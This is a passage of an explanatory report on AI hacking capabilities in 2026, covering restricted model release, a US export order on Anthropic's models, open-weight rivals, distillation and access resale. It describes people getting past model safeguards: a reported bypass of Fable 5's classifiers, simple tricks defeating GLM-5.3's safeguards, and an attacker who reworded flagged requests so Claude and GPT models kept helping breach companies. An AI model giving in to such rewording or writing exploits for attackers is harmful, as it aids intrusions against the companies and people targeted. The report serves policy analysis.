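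The first reason for the delay is the checking that people must do before Anthropic contacts a maintainer. They have to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls this human work the bottleneck. From late August to early November, reviewers got through about 140 findings a week. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the model found nothing new.

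Maintainers then have to write the fix, often as unpaid volunteers. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. They cannot safely hurry, because a bad patch can also do damage. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this process. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's scanning product for businesses used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

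In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans on request. VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. It cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which received 34 of the published reports. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one project, and a rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug. But maintainers who read about four reports for each minor flaw they confirm have reason to doubt the 94.2% figure.

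In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers patch flaws. The credits pay for AI-written patches but don't pay the volunteers who decide whether to accept them.

Delay matters more now that attackers can work faster. In a test of recently published flaws, Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration exploit for the core of Windows within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). VulnCheck has so far found attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the count could also be low because owners installed the fixes in time or because other attacks went unnoticed.

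### How much a head start is worth

Ee and Kraprayoon make the main argument for limited release, which is that AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them, so defenders need a period in which they can use it to find flaws and attackers cannot. They compare limited release to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if somebody makes and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. Based on past trends, they expected open-weight models to catch up with the best restricted models after about eight months.

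The lead was shorter for attacks on weakly defended networks. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos Preview had exceeded AISI's earlier forecasts. In June, Anthropic put Fable 5, a safeguarded model related to Mythos Preview, on general release. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done better in April, but a 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can run a model as often as he likes.

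Some defenders made good use of those months. Mozilla could find flaws, fix them and ship the patches within a single organisation, and Firefox normally updates itself. By 22 May, six weeks after the launch, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Extending the restriction would have given them more time, but would also have kept the model from defenders outside the programme for longer.

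The strongest objection to limited release is that it can miss the defenders who most need help. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies with their own security staff, while Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, water utilities and ports. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. A hospital with an account still needs someone who can use the model and test a fix without interrupting patient care. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for ready-made tools and for engineers to install them.

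Companies that sell the models also choose who may use them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because a security firm without access may lose business to one that has it. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of work. Such a body would help with disputed refusals if it could see why the company had refused access.

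Secrecy also makes the companies' claims hard to check. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document that can later be used to show that the document has not changed. Carlini and colleagues admit that a hash does not prove what the document contains, and that it could be empty. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI companies' alarming announcements are partly driven by their need for investment. AISI's tests and Mozilla's patches have since shown that such models can find and exploit real flaws. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's restrictions prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model in April.

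Defenders outside the United States also have reason to worry about government control over access. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that any country relying on a foreign model for its cyber defence can lose access within days if the government of the country that produced it orders this.

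## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models so far. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

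### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check conversations with it and block requests that look like hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

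| Date | Decision | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for access by foreigners | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations | Fable 5: none. Mythos 5: the approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the order | No change until the next day |
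| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: the approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The 26 June permission also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

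### The legal theory

Export controls usually work through a published list of items. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that drafted the 2015 rule on intrusion software, can also write privately to one company to say that it needs a licence for a particular item. This "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, and the agency does not have to invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

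Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second power fits the order badly, because Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern.

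The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US as an export to that person's home country. The rule counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, including an engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices. Under the 2015 draft, the same rule might have required a licence for colleagues in one office to share controlled technology.

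Some of Anthropic's engineers work directly with a model's parameters. Rozenshtein considers the parameters the clearest case of controlled technology, since anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. A Biden administration rule would have put the parameters of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration set that rule aside.

The parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, and an ordinary customer only sends questions and receives answers. The bureau had told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the bureau also said that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the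 Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. The House evidently thought the bureau needed the extra power, but five months later the bureau acted as if it already had it.

The government could defend its position in two ways. First, it could argue that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. With a lot of effort, engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

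Alternatively, the government could treat individual answers as the export, since an answer that helps someone build an exploit may count as controlled technology. This argument is stronger, but it supports controlling dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the entire model. Rozenshtein explains that a ban on all foreign access makes sense under this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them.

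Anthropic had a possible defence, because the rules exempt software that its maker has already made widely available. This defence would be hard to combine with the argument about remote access, because if Fable 5's users never received the model, Anthropic can hardly claim to have published it.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's legal authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little time to settle the question.

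### Why Americans lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models, and the order allowed no time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. An ordinary identity check would not have been enough either, because an American driving licence usually does not show whether its holder is a citizen.

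Business customers were even harder to sort, because many reach Anthropic's models through their own software, and requests from hundreds of employees may arrive through a single account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for such customers, advises them to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might call a restricted model, and to find out which foreign employees and contractors could use one indirectly. Some systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to.

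The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that it might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce did not lift the restriction on these staff until 26 June, two weeks into the negotiations.

### The dispute over the reason

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports the government's case as presented by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

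Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The Amazon report also included one piece of code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

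These tests are good evidence that the report did not reveal a new danger, though Anthropic ran them and had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic also did not mention the exploit code until its second statement. The first, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

Officials might reply that one successful bypass suggests there are others. Anthropic partly agrees. It does not believe any company can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and it expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But it argued that bypasses of Fable 5 would be narrow or expensive, and that monitoring would catch people who used them. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether the safeguards were perfect than about how much remaining risk justified a recall. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all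 new releases.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, as the office that does such work. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave more risk than officials will accept. Outsiders can't tell whether this is the case without seeing the evaluation.

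### The terms of the settlement

When the order ended, Lutnick listed three promises by Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The second promise also covers future models, so it will outlast the order.

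Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers on hand.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shows them its threat reports before publication.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
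- It works with the government and competitors on a common, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic describes this as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so not every item was a concession. Neither side described a test that a future model must pass or a deadline for the government's decision.

With the government's help, Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the order's harm to defenders remained after the model came back. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online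 after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### A letter in place of a rule

The same bureau had tried to control hacking tools with the draft rule of 2015, and the two attempts differ in almost every respect.

| | Draft rule of May 2015 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed a licence | Every exporter of a broad category of tools and know-how | Anthropic, for two models |
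| Countries covered | All except Canada | All, plus foreigners in the United States |
| Outside comments | Almost 300 before it could take effect | None beforehand |
| In force | Never | From the day it arrived |
| Time until the government gave it up | About ten months | 18 days |
| Effect on defenders | A threat to bug reports, malware samples and testing tools | Actual loss of both models |

The order named the models, which avoided the draft's problem of definition and told Anthropic exactly what was covered, but other developers learned much less. In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. The models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests included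 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company could not affect.

Collecting comments in 2015 was slow, but it showed officials whom the rule would hurt before it did any harm, whereas Commerce learned this about the 2026 order only after issuing it. The 26 June permission for approved defenders, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own engineers was the kind of exemption that commenters would probably have requested on the first day. Even a review within the government might have helped, but Kessler confirmed that there had been none, because is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

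The argument for a letter is speed. Public comment takes months, and a model is most valuable to an attacker while it is better than anything else available. An emergency letter followed by a proper rule could combine the advantages of both. As one way to do this, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could place models above a published technical threshold in a holding category it already keeps for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know which models were covered.

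The order probably did not keep a dangerous ability from anyone. It stopped foreign intelligence services from using Fable 5 for 18 days, but if Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the help described in the Amazon report could have got it from another model that week. The order may have prevented a more harmful use that nobody had yet worked out, but there is no public evidence of this.

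### Reactions in Washington and abroad

Critics of the order included people who want the government to be able to block models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for such a power, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to write a framework with a defined process. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

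Kessler told the same committee that more regulation does not mean more national security. His bureau has also made less use of its better-known tool, the export blacklist that did so much financial damage to NSO Group. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that by July the bureau had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

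Some suspected that the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But officials also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and give it first to a small group of vetted partners, which counts against this explanation. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". However, OpenAI received only a request. The administration says it ordered Anthropic because the company had refused when officials asked.

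Allies had no part in the decision. Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world and left them uncertain about future access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Foreign defenders waited longer for access than American ones. The approved list of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to US organisations. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for Glasswing's international partners.

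Woodward and Rogoyski want smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours, and run capable models on computers they control. They do not claim that the June outage left anyone defenceless. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a country can fix without an advanced model. The danger they describe will grow if defenders come to depend on such models, and 18 days without one could then be serious.

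### The June executive order and the bills in Congress

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an order on reviewing AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies devise a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and help it choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

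This review is voluntary, and Trump's order states that nothing in the section on reviews authorises compulsory licensing. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines the review therefore risks a letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic.

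The administration finished the details of its model evaluation framework in August and kept them secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know them. The administration has a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because other developers, customers and allied governments cannot tell what might delay a model or cut off their access to it.

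In September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a further agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

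Congress has several bills that would put the power to stop a model into law, but has passed none of them. Two of the four members who questioned Lutnick in June were sponsoring such bills by 23 July, so they evidently objected to the method rather than to the power itself. Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models in an emergency, including models that a company used only internally, according to the analysis *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

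Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two proposals from early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they require before a release:

- The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models.
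- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

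Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that none of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas a Senate draft from September would have. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act unchanged, officials could stop a model long before the standards for judging models took effect.

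## Open-weight models, copying and resale of access

Anthropic could obey the June order because its models ran on its own servers, where it could switch them off. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. Restricted access therefore works only until somebody releases an open-weight model that is about as good.

A company can get around a limit on access to a model in three ways. It can develop an equally capable model independently, train its own model on the better model's answers (distillation), or have a subsidiary buy the access it can't buy directly. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model is a useful case because two governments tested it within a week, and critics suspected Moonshot of having distilled American models to build it.

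### The tests of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot had published the model's parameters. The main test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into an attack in stages: reproduce the crash, read and change the browser's memory, take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing.

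*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The difference was larger at the last stage, where Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 could do a fair amount of the work on an exploit, but an attacker would have had to finish it.

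The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. If the attempts were independent, one success in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap.

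The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal without approved access to an American model, the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than these scores suggest.

The assessment had other limits. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only some of the usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers planted. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it a way in.

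### GLM-5.3 and the models that followed

GLM-5.3 soon overtook Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. The Chinese company Z.ai announced it on 14 August, having trained it in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners access and held the parameters back for two weeks while it tested the safeguards, a much shorter version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Z.ai then released the parameters, which nobody can reverse.

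In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model in late September. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Abdullahi (2026) covered the result under the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

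In the most concrete test, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No company hosting the model blocked the work.

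Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000, so a beginner could not have repeated it for $1,000. The researchers spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Even so, in April Anthropic had cited work of this kind as a reason not to release a model publicly, and six months later anyone could download a model that did some of it.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real flaws, the version for release solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the original Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, while the rest of the training more than doubled it from Kimi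 K3's level. Moonshot measured a score of 85.7% for the rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so the removal did little to limit attackers who could use DeepSeek instead.

In November the testing company Vals found DeepSeek only slightly behind OpenAI's restricted hacking model, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). Other measurements put open-weight models months behind. The following estimates come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the research group Epoch AI, which also published Barry's work.

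| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's internal tests | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI's separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI's separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| The 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI's index of general ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |

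Most of these figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show whether the gap shrank or grew during 2026. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 came close less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sooner than the eight months Ee and Kraprayoon had expected.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the others on that network, but an attacker can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

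### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the original model's parameters. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to an account of the accusation on longform.social, the companies used proxy services to hide where the requests came from, and DeepSeek sent only about 150,000 of the requests, or 1%.

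Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators targeted Claude's skill at software engineering and at carrying out long tasks.

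The figures show why such copying is hard to spot. Spread evenly, they come to

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26$$

exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic would have had to notice that the accounts belonged together.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and the company was asking for stricter export controls when it made the accusation. According to the Atlantic Council, OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation, which gives the accusation some support. Neither the accusation nor the suspensions show how much any Chinese model gained from the copying.

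Distillation is also a poor explanation for the spread of hacking skills specifically. Operators with fake accounts could reach Anthropic's public models, but not Mythos Preview, which only vetted partners had. The public models' safeguards block much of the hacking work that a copier would want to collect. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results, which would make sense if the model had copied good programming from systems that refused to write exploits. But Kimi K3 could also have produced these results if Moonshot had not trained it on exploits.

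GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can teach a model to exploit vulnerabilities without training it on a better model's answers. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, so the model can learn from its own attempts. Stricter action against distillation might have slowed Z.ai's general progress, if Z.ai relied on distillation, but it would not have stopped the model from learning this way.

### Sales to Singapore

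According to the Atlantic Council, the *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military.

The sales were apparently legal. The list restricts Pentagon purchases but not sales by American companies, and export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' use of AI. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model", but the June order treated such queries as exports.

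For now, each company sets its own rules. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but prohibits distillation. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. Anthropic said in February that it did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI or Google may therefore serve the Singapore office of a Chinese company that Anthropic turns away.

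### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council draws on its *Mythical Beasts* research on spyware to argue that the United States is repeating an old mistake:

1. Controls on named firms and countries failed against spyware, because vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries.
2. Companies that want restricted AI can use the same corporate devices.
3. Rules should therefore cover the whole market, including resellers, owners and key staff.

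The spyware controls partly worked. The American blacklist badly damaged NSO Group, and QuaDream closed despite having a subsidiary abroad, but customers could still buy spyware from other sellers.

The claim about corporate structures has better support, although QuaDream was a seller looking for customers and the Singapore subsidiaries are buyers. A closer precedent is Hacking Team, which used an American proxy to buy from Netragard. Unlike Netragard, OpenAI can monitor what a customer does and close the account, as it did with the Alibaba users.

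Some of the proposed rules would help more than others. If AI companies and their resellers had to find out who ultimately owns each business customer, they would at least know when they were serving Alibaba. That rule would do less about the 25,000 fraudulent accounts, whose operators were already lying about who they were. Tracking key staff makes more sense for spyware than for AI. A few spyware engineers can take their knowledge to a new firm and start again, but AI researchers who leave a restricted company still need enormous computing power to train a leading model.

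Computing power is scarce and concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90% of the computing power used for leading models, and the cost of training these models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. AI therefore has far fewer possible suppliers than the spyware market, which has hundreds of firms, and governments can watch AI suppliers more easily.

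China's 10% was still enough for Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek to stay within months of the American companies. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia hardware, so some of its computing power may have come from chips that got past the controls. Once one developer publishes a capable model, everyone can have it. A spyware firm has a commercial reason to choose its customers, but Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 away, so rules about resellers and owners cannot affect the people who download it.

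The Atlantic Council partly accepts this. It wants the United States to work with allies, because limits on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accomplish little if buyers can turn to Chinese labs instead. But its proposals are mainly about who buys from American companies. They would help most when American models are clearly better than any free model, and GLM-5.3 has reduced that advantage.

### The value of a few months

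Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". Uren wanted governments to focus on better security and prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

A young man in Addis Ababa used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers obtained his working files from a computer he had hacked and was using for his attacks. He gave the models vague instructions, claimed to have permission, and let them find weaknesses and write the code. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Uren thought the man could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine.

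This is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires a restricted model. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because it could write difficult exploits. Four weeks after Uren's article, Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model, failed to complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The restriction was probably still denying attackers some capability in June. Uren's description was much more accurate by September, when GLM-5.3 was available.

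The case for delay is that it gives defenders the head start that Ee and Kraprayoon wanted, which UK AISI calls "preparation time". When open models approached Mythos Preview, OpenAI and Anthropic had better models, so defenders with access to those could still be several months ahead. As long as that continues, each new model gives defenders another chance to find flaws before attackers do.

Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's reply that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who thinks attackers benefit sooner, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

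The length of the gap won't settle the argument by itself, because a delay helps only if people use it to repair flaws. A rough measure of what a delay achieves is

$$G = N \cdot r \cdot f$$

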